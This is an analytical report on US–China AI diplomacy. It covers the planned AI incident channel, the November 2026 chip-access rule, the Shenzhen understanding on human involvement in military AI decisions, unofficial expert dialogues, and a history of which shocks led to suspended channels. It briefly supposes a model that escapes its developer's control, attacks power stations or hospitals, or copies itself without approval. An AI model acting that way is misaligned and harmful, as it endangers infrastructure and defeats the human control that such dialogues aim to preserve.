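The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to every trade dispute. In a video call in early November, Greer pressed He on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, while He complained about American trade restrictions (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). The same few people would have to find time for AI. If the trade truce collapsed in January, Beijing could end the AI meetings by refusing another round of talks, without announcing anything about AI.

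Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions. That habit suits tariffs, but it could harm talks on how to test dangerous models, because each side may withhold information until it gets something in return.

The incident channel needs more protection than the dialogue. Ministers can postpone a discussion of testing methods by a month without much harm, but a warning about a model attacking power stations is useless a month late. A trade dispute could delay an alert if staff must first ask Bessent or He for permission to send it. The channel could keep working while ministers argue if it connects technical staff who have standing permission to send and answer alerts.

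### The chip rule of November 16

American export controls stop Chinese companies from importing the most advanced AI chips, but the companies have been able to rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in South-East Asia. A company can send its data there over the internet, train its model remotely and download the finished model, all without the chips entering China.

On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip Chinese companies could still buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said they were ordering few.

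Like the affiliates rule of September 2025, the new rule closed a gap in existing controls during a trade truce. Washington had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When asked on November 16 whether the agreement would affect the leaders' meeting, Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" groups but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She spoke in the afternoon in Beijing, before the working day began in Washington, so she was probably not responding to the chip rule.

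Beijing then weighed how to respond to the rule, Stan reported that month, but Xi did not call off the meeting. He and Trump met on November 19 and discussed AI at some length, even though the rule struck directly at China's AI industry.

Washington went further within days. On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared beside a report that the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, including one linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Beijing still extended its suspension of some mineral export controls that day. It had responded to the affiliates rule within ten days, but by early December 2026 it was not known to have imposed any specific penalty for the chip measures.

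Beijing may only be waiting to retaliate, since doing so before the Miami summit would have put the meeting at risk. The commerce ministry's investigation of American trade barriers will still be open after the summit and could give Beijing a legal basis for acting then. Chinese companies' weak demand for the H200 might also have reduced the harm to China, though it would not make up for losing rented access to better chips.

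The dispute also showed the limits of Bessent's authority. He runs the AI talks, but the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick writes the chip rules. Bessent had publicly acknowledged differences between Treasury and Commerce over chips, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying everyone was following Trump's instructions. Chinese negotiators cannot be sure that an understanding with him on chip rules will stop Commerce from issuing another one.

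### What Shenzhen added

BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not seem to come from any text either government has published, and it is unclear what the guardrails would require or who would check them. Such an agreement would be a change for Trump, who had resisted new guardrails two months earlier.

Bessent described one element on November 20, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Caixin's headline on the meeting was less specific, reporting that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

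Bessent's version goes well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he described its scope in two ways, first as "any" military decision and then as "major" military actions and operations. An air-defence system that fires on its own at an incoming missile makes a military decision, but hardly anyone would call that a major operation. Without a written text, each government can choose the reading that suits the weapons it wants to build.

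It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of November 17, neither government had announced a separate date, and a week later a Caixin photo caption still described the exchange as planned for that month. Officials may have held it quietly, or Washington may have counted the Shenzhen talks, which Bessent had said beforehand would "advance" the dialogue. If the two sides let the date slip, that would not yet mean the dialogue had lapsed, though the 2024 talks ended that way.

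### How long experts expect it to last

Chinese commentators were fairly optimistic after the September summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). He was referring to the whole summit, which also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. He reasons that channels run by officials depend less on whether the two leaders get along. That may prove true in time, but in its first two months the AI dialogue progressed mainly when Trump and Xi met.

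A contributor to the DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* sees a "real incentive" for China to support an AI protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The contributor also expects Beijing to keep speeding up development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because it sees them as a chance to overtake competitors. China could therefore value warnings about accidents while resisting any discussion that might slow its companies down, and Trump's position is much the same.

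Elmgren and Koh base their advice on how existing hotlines have performed. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the EP-3 collision in 2001. A call on the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, so the link is of little use in a fast-moving AI incident even when relations are good. They want civilian agencies to run the AI channel, because political shocks seem to disrupt military institutions more. They also want staff to use the channel regularly for routine exchanges, so that an alert does not depend on a line that has gone unused for months.

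The second suggestion, using the channel regularly, could help more, because officials would know each other and would notice any silence at once. A civilian channel may survive a dispute between the armed forces, as over the EP-3, but it may not survive a Taiwan crisis. In 2022, Beijing suspended civilian cooperation on climate and drugs together with the military talks.

A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, takes the military maritime talks as its model. It argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some value in it. A coordinating group would supervise smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who would agree on definitions, share information, set up alert procedures and review incidents afterwards.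 Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, including cases like the stray drone.

The maritime talks have survived since 1998, but China's cancellation in 2022 stopped them for 20 months. A yearly safety discussion can recover from such a gap, but 20 months would be a very long time for an alert line to be out of service, given how fast AI is developing.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, would start smaller, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could delay even those. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants more ambitious talks. He points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Discussing such requirements would make the dialogue more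 useful, but would also bring it closer to the competition between American and Chinese companies, where both governments are least willing to accept limits.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and creating a framework that others could extend. A state government would be a less obvious target for Beijing in a dispute over Taiwan arms sales. It could share testing methods and perhaps safety rules, but it has no authority over export controls or the armed forces and could not speak for Washington in an emergency.

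## 2019–2026: unofficial AI dialogues that continued through the freezes

Washington and Beijing held no official talks on AI safety for more than two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called this "remarkable" given how fast the technology was moving. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Xiao Qian is deputy director, has co-hosted 14 rounds of an unofficial AI dialogue with Americans since 2019. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West.

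### Who meets, and what they produce

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed the dialogue to CISS in the summer of 2019. Its organisers feared an arms race in which each country, thinking the other careless, would rush AI weapons into service before making them safe. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that each side wrote memos before the early rounds on how AI systems could fail. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers, which weakened the argument for deploying weapons before they were safe.

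Most rounds bring together more than 30 people. John Allen, a retired general, first led the American team, followed by Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden. The Chinese team has included retired senior colonels and Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) ends its list of Chinese members with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

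The dialogue's main product is a glossary, first published in August 2024. It mostly sets each government's official definitions side by side without trying to merge them. If one country calls a weapon "autonomous" whenever it picks its own targets, and the other only if nobody can switch it off, they could sign the same ban and still disagree about which weapons it covered. By spring 2024 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had jointly interpreted 25. In February 2025 they exchanged 20 more terms about AI risks and defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

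The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution writes scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, without revealing which country owns it. Americans and Chinese sometimes play on the same team, so they have to work out together how to stop an escalation that neither side wants. The experts discussed drone swarms, among other cases, in Milan in September 2023, in a session led by Michael Sellitto of Anthropic (CISS, 2023).

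The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are for scientists, and not only American and Chinese ones. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023. The participants publish joint statements:

- **Beijing, March 2024:** The scientists named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons.
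- **Venice, September 2024:** They proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes.
- **London, April 2026:** They warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

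Other dialogue series cover AI alongside business or foreign policy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund hold a yearly dialogue on the digital economy. They publish its recommendations, and the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) covers chips, electric cars, data transfers and AI. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) hosts a more senior group, whose American chairs are Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Its Chinese members have included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and a senior vice-president of the technology company Baidu.

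### The meetings beside the freezes

| Period | Official relations | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Other unofficial meetings on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 – July 2022 | Trade war, pandemic, partial recovery | Beijing, Munich, then four rounds online | – |
| August 2022 – mid-November 2023 | China's eight measures; the balloon; one round of arms-control talks | Milan, September 2023 | IDAIS near Oxford, October 2023 |
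| Mid-November 2023 – January 2025 | Military talks restored; one round of AI talks; arms-control talks suspended | Munich, Bali, Venice | IDAIS in Beijing and Venice; CPIFA online; digital economy in Washington |
| February – October 2025 | Tariff escalation; no official AI talks | Munich, February 2025 | CPIFA and CISS–Carnegie online; IDAIS in Shanghai; digital economy in Beijing |
| November 2025 – April 2026 | Trade truce; no official AI talks | Dubai, Munich | Nuclear and AI dialogue in Beijing; IDAIS in London |

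Fu and Allen (2020) explained in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue moved online because of Covid-19, not a political quarrel. Its organisers had begun meeting in third countries by February 2020, well before the 2022 freeze. CISS (2022) dates the sixth round to April 7, 2022, four months before Pelosi landed in Taipei.

The record is weakest for the months after her visit. The eighth round took place in Milan on September 29, 2023, almost 18 months after the sixth. The seventh was held in between, but it is not clear whether it came before or after China's eight measures. At the seventh round, the teams set up a working group on terminology, which first met by video on August 10, apparently in 2023. By then Blinken had been to Beijing and relations were improving. The military talks were still suspended during the Milan round,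 so the experts resumed first, but the military talks followed less than three months later.

The evidence is better for 2024. China suspended the arms-control consultations on July 17, and three weeks later the group led by Mundie and Summers met by video (CPIFA, 2024). The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met in Bali in June (CISS, 2024) and met again in Venice on October 7 (CISS, 2024).

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich on February 13 and 14, 2025, days after the first new tariffs, but did not meet again for nine months. In 2024 they had met about every four months. They next met in Dubai on November 15 and 16, according to CISS (2025), two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan. The gap may have had ordinary causes such as scheduling or money, but it covered almost the whole tariff escalation.

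Other groups filled the gap. On April 3, 2025, the day after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, CISS and the Carnegie Endowment held an online dialogue about AI, according to CISS (2025). Rick Waters, who had run the State Department's China office during the balloon dispute, co-chaired it. The digital economy group was in session in Beijing when the leaders met in Busan. Its meeting ran from October 28 to 31, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026). In mid-December, as Washington was announcing its $11 billion Taiwan arms package, experts in Beijing discussed AI and nuclear security at a dialogue supported by CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation (CUSEF, 2025).

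Unofficial contact on AI therefore continued through every dispute with reliable dates, though no single dialogue series met as often as usual through all of them. IDAIS cannot show whether such contact continued through the 2022 freeze, because it began only two weeks before the Woodside summit.

### Why they are hard to stop, and what could stop them

Unofficial talks need no ministerial visits or foreign ministry announcements, so a government has little to cancel. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams initially published nothing about their discussions, which Meserole thought took pressure off the participants. Suspending talks works as a protest only if other people notice, and few would have noticed the end of a private meeting.

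Meeting in a third country also helps. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues* recommends fairly neutral places such as Singapore and Switzerland. Four of the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds took place in Munich in February, when the city hosts a large security conference that many participants might attend anyway. Participants who meet in a third country also don't need a visa from the other side. The digital economy group has met in Washington and Beijing, so either government could stop a meeting by refusing visas.

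Private money protects the talks from official budget cuts but makes them depend on a few donors. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute have paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that this funding explains why expert work on AI survived when climate cooperation did not. The comparison is a little unfair, because the climate cooperation Li describes was official, and official AI talks lapsed as well.

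Above all, the talks need political permission. Chinese scholars at state universities and retired officers are unlikely to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans against Beijing's wishes. Unofficial status does not always protect talks, as Beijing showed in 2010 when it postponed the Sanya Initiative, a meeting of retired officers, over arms sales to Taiwan. Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the AI dialogue harder to hold. Beijing wanted foreign AI experts in Shanghai during the week of the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that China's premier opened the conference and that IDAIS met in the city around the same time.

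### Did the experts shape the Lima statement?

The strongest evidence that the dialogues influenced governments is the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had reported that the American and Chinese experts shared an understanding that humans "must maintain control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl later said the teams were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest went further and credited the glossary for the endorsement.

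The dates make Forrest's claim doubtful. The glossary came out less than three months before the Lima meeting, but by Sullivan's account the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were working on it by November 2023. The experts might have reached their understanding before then, since they had been discussing military AI for four years, but they did not publish it until the following April.

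Even an earlier date would not show that the governments got the idea from the experts, because Kahl had served in the Biden administration and could have brought its thinking to the dialogue. The people who credit the experts also organised or paid for their meetings. Chinese participants could plausibly have helped officials in Beijing see that the proposal was not a trap, but the public evidence shows only that the experts and the presidents agreed on the same principle. After Lima, the presidents clearly influenced the experts, who used the presidents' statement as the starting point for their work on AI and nuclear weapons at the Dubai round.

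Nine rounds of expert discussion did not prevent the two governments from arriving at their first official AI talks, in Geneva, with different expectations about the agenda. The Brookings article, published a few weeks before the meeting, had expressed the hope that official and unofficial talks would "inform one another". Ryan Hass, who leads the American side of the unofficial dialogue with Kahl, later called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because of the governments' differing expectations.

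The 2026 plans also overlap with an earlier proposal. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents, three months before the governments agreed on a channel for it. But the governments may not have been acting on Xiao's proposal, since American researchers had proposed an AI hotline in 2024, and by spring 2026 officials had their own reasons to worry about powerful models.

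### Contact or agreement?

Experts cannot replace the AI incident channel. If an American model began attacking Chinese hospitals, a Brookings scholar could phone Xiao, but Chinese officials would not know whether the scholar had the facts or was only repeating what Washington wanted them to hear. The scholar also could not order the developer to shut the model down. The experts cannot inspect laboratories or weapons to check what the other side has told them. Schneider said in 2025 that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were "still waiting" for comparable Chinese ones.

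These dialogues also carry some risk. Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced their own country's systems are.

Supporters think the meetings are worth holding because they keep knowledge ready for the next time governments want to talk. Edelman pointed out that officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. Hass has found progress "very jagged", with several fruitless meetings before a sudden advance, so a series that stopped whenever relations were bad might never reach that advance. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua participant, expects agreement among experts to "eventually support official talks".

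Sceptics doubt that such agreement means much. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports seeking dialogue but warns that the Communist Party's aims for AI tightly constrain Chinese scientists and companies. A Chinese expert who sincerely fears a runaway system may still be unable to change official policy. On the American side, Li notes that participants work largely apart from the security specialists who brief Congress, and that there is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards.

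The people who negotiate with China are also less hopeful than those who attend the unofficial talks. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly every subject. The poll is tiny, and Kimmel found most respondents through professional contacts, but the difference is what one would expect if the dialogue participants seldom have to get an agreement past their own governments.

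After the September summit, Chinese commentary close to the negotiations called for agreed definitions of a "major" risk and a serious loss of control. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already worked on levels of risk and the term "loss of control" in Dubai, and they returned to both topics in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026). Officials could start from that work, though neither government has said it will.

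## Which events lead to a cut, and how summits end it

Between June 1989 and November 2026, at least 24 shocks put official US–China channels at risk. Beijing made the first cut after ten of them, and Washington after six. After the other eight, neither government appears to have cut any channel.

In the table below, cuts include formal suspensions, refused meetings and postponed visits. The table leaves out channels that lapsed, such as the 2024 AI talks, because no single shock ended them. The months are approximate, and where a shock interrupted several channels, they refer to the one in brackets.

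| Date | Shock | Who cut first | What they cut | Months until it resumed | Meeting before it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Killings in Beijing | US | High-level and military contacts | 53 (military talks) | None; the presidents met weeks later |
| May 1995 | Visa for Lee Teng-hui | China | Senior visits, arms-control and human rights talks | 6 (Pentagon visit) | Clinton–Jiang, New York |
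| March 1996 | Chinese missile launches near Taiwan | US | Chinese defence minister's visit | 8 | Clinton–Jiang, Manila |
| April 1997 | Newt Gingrich visits Taiwan | Neither | – | – | – |
| May 1999 | Belgrade embassy bombing | China | Military, arms-control and human rights talks | 8 (defence talks) | Clinton–Jiang, Auckland |
| April 2001 | EP-3 collision | US | Most military exchanges | 20 (defence talks) | Bush–Jiang, Texas |
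| November 2007 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China | Maritime talks, port calls | 3 (maritime talks) | Defence officials, Washington |
| October 2008 | $6.5 billion arms package | China | Some military exchanges, proliferation talks | 5 (defence talks) | Hillary Clinton in Beijing |
| January 2010 | $6.4 billion arms package | China | Some military exchanges, arms-control talks | 8 (maritime talks) | Defence ministers, Hanoi |
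| September 2011 | $5.9 billion arms package | China | An admiral's visit, two exercises, a band tour | 12 (anti-piracy drill) | Defence ministers, Washington |
| December 2015 | $1.8 billion arms package | Neither | – | – | – |
| December 2016 | Trump takes a call from Tsai Ing-wen | Neither | – | – | – |
| May 2018 | Chinese missiles on disputed islands | US | Invitation to the RIMPAC exercise | No known restart | – |
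| September 2018 | US sanctions, tariffs and an arms sale | China | Joint staff talks, a trade round, a port call | 2 (port call) | Security dialogue, Washington |
| August 2019 | $8 billion sale of F-16s | Neither | – | – | – |
| 2020 | Pandemic, Hong Kong law, spying claims | US | Peace Corps, Fulbright, Houston consulate | No known restart | – |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China | Eight channels | 3 (climate), 17 (defence talks) | Biden–Xi, Bali and Woodside |
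| February 2023 | Chinese balloon | US, then China | Blinken's trip; defence ministers' calls | 4 (trip), 14 (call) | Sullivan–Wang, Vienna; Biden–Xi, Woodside |
| April 2023 | Kevin McCarthy meets Tsai | Neither | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | Four small arms sales | China | Arms-control consultations | No known restart | – |
| November 2024 | $2 billion of arms sales | China | One defence ministers' meeting | 10 (video call) | Trump–Xi telephone call |
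| April 2025 | Tariffs above 100 percent | Neither | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | $11 billion arms package | Neither | – | – | – |
| November 2026 | New limits on access to AI chips | Neither so far | – | – | – |

Twenty-four cases are too few for statistical analysis, and several are hard to classify. Three disputes overlapped in September 2018, so their effects cannot be separated in that row. The length of a cut also depends on the channel. After Pelosi's visit, climate talks took three months to resume, while calls between theatre commanders took 25 months.

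Successful threats are missing from the record, because no shock occurs when a warning from Beijing persuades a president to shelve an arms sale. China was also much weaker in 1995 than in 2022, and its leaders may have weighed such disputes differently then.

### Three provocations without a suspension

In April 1997, a year after the missile crisis, House Speaker Newt Gingrich flew to Taiwan and met Lee Teng-hui. He had just visited mainland China, where he said he had told its leaders that the United States would defend Taiwan. Beijing protested but did little else. Kan records no break in military visits. General John Shalikashvili, the most senior American officer, went to China the following month, and in August his Chinese counterpart boarded an American nuclear attack submarine.

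AP's *A richer, stronger China warns Pelosi not to visit Taiwan* attributes this restraint to Beijing's other priorities. China was about to get Hong Kong back from Britain, and Jiang wanted to complete its return from the diplomatic isolation that followed 1989. Gingrich had helped by meeting him in Beijing. Gingrich later said he had made a deal with the Chinese about the trip, according to the South China Morning Post. He went to Taiwan from Japan to avoid arriving directly from the mainland.

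Party politics may also have mattered. Gingrich was a Republican, so Clinton's White House could fairly easily distance itself from him, as The Conversation pointed out. Pelosi belonged to Biden's own party, so Beijing could assume that she had his approval.

On December 2, 2016, President-elect Trump took a phone call from Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. No American president or president-elect was known to have spoken to a Taiwanese leader since 1979. China complained to Washington, but its foreign minister, Wang Yi, mostly blamed Taiwan and called the conversation a "small trick". Nine days later, Trump asked why the United States should be bound by its one-China policy unless China made a deal on trade and other matters.

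Beijing still did not announce a halt to any dialogue. Barack Obama was president until January 20, and his officials had promptly reaffirmed the one-China policy, so suspending talks with them would have punished the wrong people. Xi instead held off speaking to Trump again until February 9, 2017, when Trump agreed, at Xi's request, to honour the policy. They met at Mar-a-Lago two months later.

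The third case came eight months after Pelosi's visit. On April 5, 2023, Kevin McCarthy, her successor as Speaker, met Tsai at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library in California. China held three days of military drills around Taiwan and imposed sanctions on the library and on a think tank that had hosted Tsai, but it did not suspend any more talks.

The three military meetings China cancelled in 2022 had not resumed, so it had fewer left to cancel. The American think tank FPRI (2023) also argued that repeating the 2022 drills at the same scale would have achieved little, because China's forces had already practised for a blockade and established a higher level of routine pressure on the island. Other countries would also have found it easier to call a large response excessive, since Tsai's visit was a much milder provocation than the one in 2022.

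Some Chinese analysts in the study by Scobell and colleagues believed the Biden administration had worked privately to keep McCarthy from going to Taiwan. If so, Beijing had a reason to reward the compromise with a milder response.

### What predicts a cut

Whether an event breaks with precedent is a poor guide to whether China will suspend cooperation. The 1995 visa for Lee overturned decades of American practice and led to a broad suspension, but Trump's telephone call was at least as unusual and led to none. Pelosi's visit had a precedent, yet it led to the widest cut in the table. Arms sales to Taiwan were routine by 2010, and China still suspended exchanges over them.

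Beijing denies that earlier visits justify later ones. Zhang Jun, its ambassador to the United Nations, said of Gingrich's trip that "a previous mistake does not make the following mistake legitimate" (Shattuck 2026, *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*). Chinese experts told China Daily that the stronger response in 2022 was justified because Washington had spent recent years hollowing out the one-China principle (Zhang 2022, *Response to island trip seen as reasonable*). On this view, Beijing was reacting to the direction of American policy, and Pelosi's visit was only the latest sign of it. This explanation is plausible, but it could explain almost any response after the fact.

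The rank of the American official does not explain suspensions much better. Gingrich, Pelosi and McCarthy were all Speaker of the House, but only Pelosi's actions led to a suspension. Location does not explain the difference either, because McCarthy met Tsai in the United States, where Americans had also received Lee in 1995. The party explanation fits all three Speakers, since only Pelosi belonged to the president's party. But three cases are weak evidence, and party cannot explain why only some arms sales lead to a suspension, because the president approves all of them.

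A planned leaders' meeting seems to restrain Beijing more. Beijing held back in 1997, when it was preparing for Jiang's visit to Washington, and in December 2025, when it was preparing for Trump's visit to Beijing. Yet it suspended military exchanges in January 2010, less than three months before Hu Jintao was due in Washington for the Nuclear Security Summit. It also cut cooperation in August 2022, when Biden's and Xi's officials were already discussing a November meeting. An approaching summit has more often led Beijing to make a narrow cut, or reverse it quickly, than to make no cut at all.

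In *The Cost-Balancing Theory* (2023), the political scientist Ketian Zhang argues more broadly that China coerces other states when it badly needs a reputation for resolve and the economic cost is low. Her earlier *Cautious Bully* (2019) examined the role of reputation in China's behaviour in the South China Sea.

The theory explains well why Beijing retaliates against Washington by suspending dialogues. Halting a military meeting doesn't reduce China's exports or jobs, while a trade boycott of the United States would hurt Chinese companies. Beijing has been freer to use trade against small countries. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in its capital, China boycotted Lithuanian goods and pressured German companies that used them. Shattuck notes that Lithuania found other markets, and that in 2026 Beijing agreed to reopen its diplomatic office in Lithuania.

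Ketian Zhang acknowledges in *Coercion in Cross-Strait Relations* (2023) that her theory does not fully explain China's response to George H. W. Bush's sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan in 1992, when economic concerns were prominent. The sale was a far larger breach of the 1982 communiqué than several that later led to suspensions. China had no military talks to stop in 1992 because Washington had cut them off in 1989 and had not yet restored them.

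China's other means of retaliation have not consistently replaced cuts to cooperation. In December 2025, it answered the $11 billion package with sanctions and drills but left the dialogues in place, which suggests that other measures can substitute for cuts. In 2022, however, it combined drills and bans on Taiwanese food with eight cuts to cooperation.

How much each side values a channel is a good guide to which talks Beijing will stop, but a poor guide to when it will stop them. In 2022 Beijing cancelled work on several of the Biden administration's priorities but spared trade talks, which The Diplomat called "arguably China's top priority". It usually cuts military exchanges first, because Washington asks for them most often. According to Roll Call's *U.S. China Mil-to-Mil Ties Set to Reach Historic High* (2015), American officials see these contacts as a way to prevent miscalculation,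 while China has treated them "less as a tool and more as a signal".

### A rule for deciding when to suspend

These explanations combine into one rule. Let *S* be the value of the signal a government sends by suspending a channel, *L* the loss from closing it, and *A* the net value of the government's best alternative. The government should suspend the channel if *S* − *L* is greater than both zero and *A*.

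Suppose Washington announces a large arms package and Beijing is deciding how to respond. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Invented points, from Beijing's side | Yearly military talk | AI incident line |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the signal (*S*) | 6 | 7 |
| Loss from closing the channel (*L*) | 2 | 6 |
| Net value of suspending (*S* − *L*) | 4 | 1 |
| Net value of sanctions on arms companies (*A*) | 2 | 2 |
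| Better choice | Suspend | Impose sanctions |

Closing the AI line sends a slightly stronger signal because it would alarm more people. But Beijing might need the line while it is closed. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a serious American AI incident in that period, and that hearing about it late would do China 100 points of harm. The expected loss is 5 points, and criticism from other countries adds 1, for a total of 6.

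If Chinese officials put the chance of an AI accident at only 1 percent, the loss falls to 2 points, and suspending the line is worth 5, more than the sanctions. The choice changes at 4 percent. In this example, whether Beijing keeps the line open therefore depends on how likely it thinks an accident is, however angry it is about Taiwan.

An upcoming summit changes the first column. If suspending the military talk carried a 50 percent risk of losing a summit worth 10 points, the loss would rise from 2 to 7, and the net value would fall to −1. If sanctions carried only a 10 percent risk, they would still be worth 1 point, so Beijing would choose sanctions and keep the talk.

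In practice, a government can suspend talks and impose sanctions at the same time. It should then ask only whether the added benefit of the suspension outweighs the harm. The strength of the signal also depends partly on what the government gives up, since a larger sacrifice is more convincing. A harsh protest can backfire, because if Washington goes ahead with the next arms sale despite the greater consequences, it shows a stronger commitment to Taiwan than it would have if Beijing had stayed quiet.

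Some of the Americans whom Scobell and colleagues interviewed said that restraint earns little credit because neither side notices what the other has chosen not to do. When Beijing quietly keeps a working group open, Washington is likely to treat that as normal, so Beijing can send a message more easily with a visible cut. Godwin and Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* studies China's long-standing practice of issuing graded warnings before it retaliates. A suspension lets China act on those warnings without using force.

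China may even benefit from closing some military channels. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese leaders fear that an effective hotline would encourage American surveillance close to their coast by making collisions easier to manage. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Yun Sun likewise argues that Beijing sometimes sees brinkmanship as a way to win concessions, as long as it does not expect the Americans to start a war.

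This reasoning applies poorly to an AI incident line. Beijing gains nothing from being unsure whether a model attacking a Chinese power company has escaped its developer's control. But it could gain from uncertainty about military AI if it thought the risk of an accident would make American commanders more cautious.

China can also leave a line formally open but not answer it. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". The foundation concludes that silence means Chinese leaders do not see an immediate danger of escalation. This inference is risky during a crisis, because the leaders may be wrong about the danger or still arguing about what to say.

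China does use some lines promptly. Its army and India's have at least six along their disputed border, where brigade and battalion commanders can talk as soon as a clash begins, without waiting out the 48-hour response period that applies to China's higher-level lines. Chinese and Indian soldiers face each other at close range, so both armies would suffer quickly if a call went unanswered. But China has left calls from the Philippines unanswered, so having a line and a local dispute is not enough to ensure a prompt response.

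### How American and Chinese cuts differ

CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, points out that both governments have cut back military ties to show displeasure. They usually object to different things. Nine of Beijing's ten cuts were at least partly protests over Taiwan, and the other was over the Belgrade bombing. Washington's cuts followed Chinese actions such as the killings of 1989, the missile launches of 1996 and the balloon flight.

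When Beijing suspends contacts, it generally wants Washington to stop something that Washington intends to keep doing, such as selling weapons, so the suspension is part of a continuing negotiation. Washington has more often punished an act that China could not take back. In 2001 and in Trump's first term, American officials also doubted that the contacts were worth having, so they felt little need to restore them.

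The two governments also stop talks differently. China's foreign or defence ministry announces a suspension or declines an invitation, and can reverse either if the leadership orders it. The United States more often legislates its cuts or closes an office altogether. Congress wrote the 1989 arms ban into law and later did the same with China's exclusion from RIMPAC, so a president who wanted better relations could not simply drop them.

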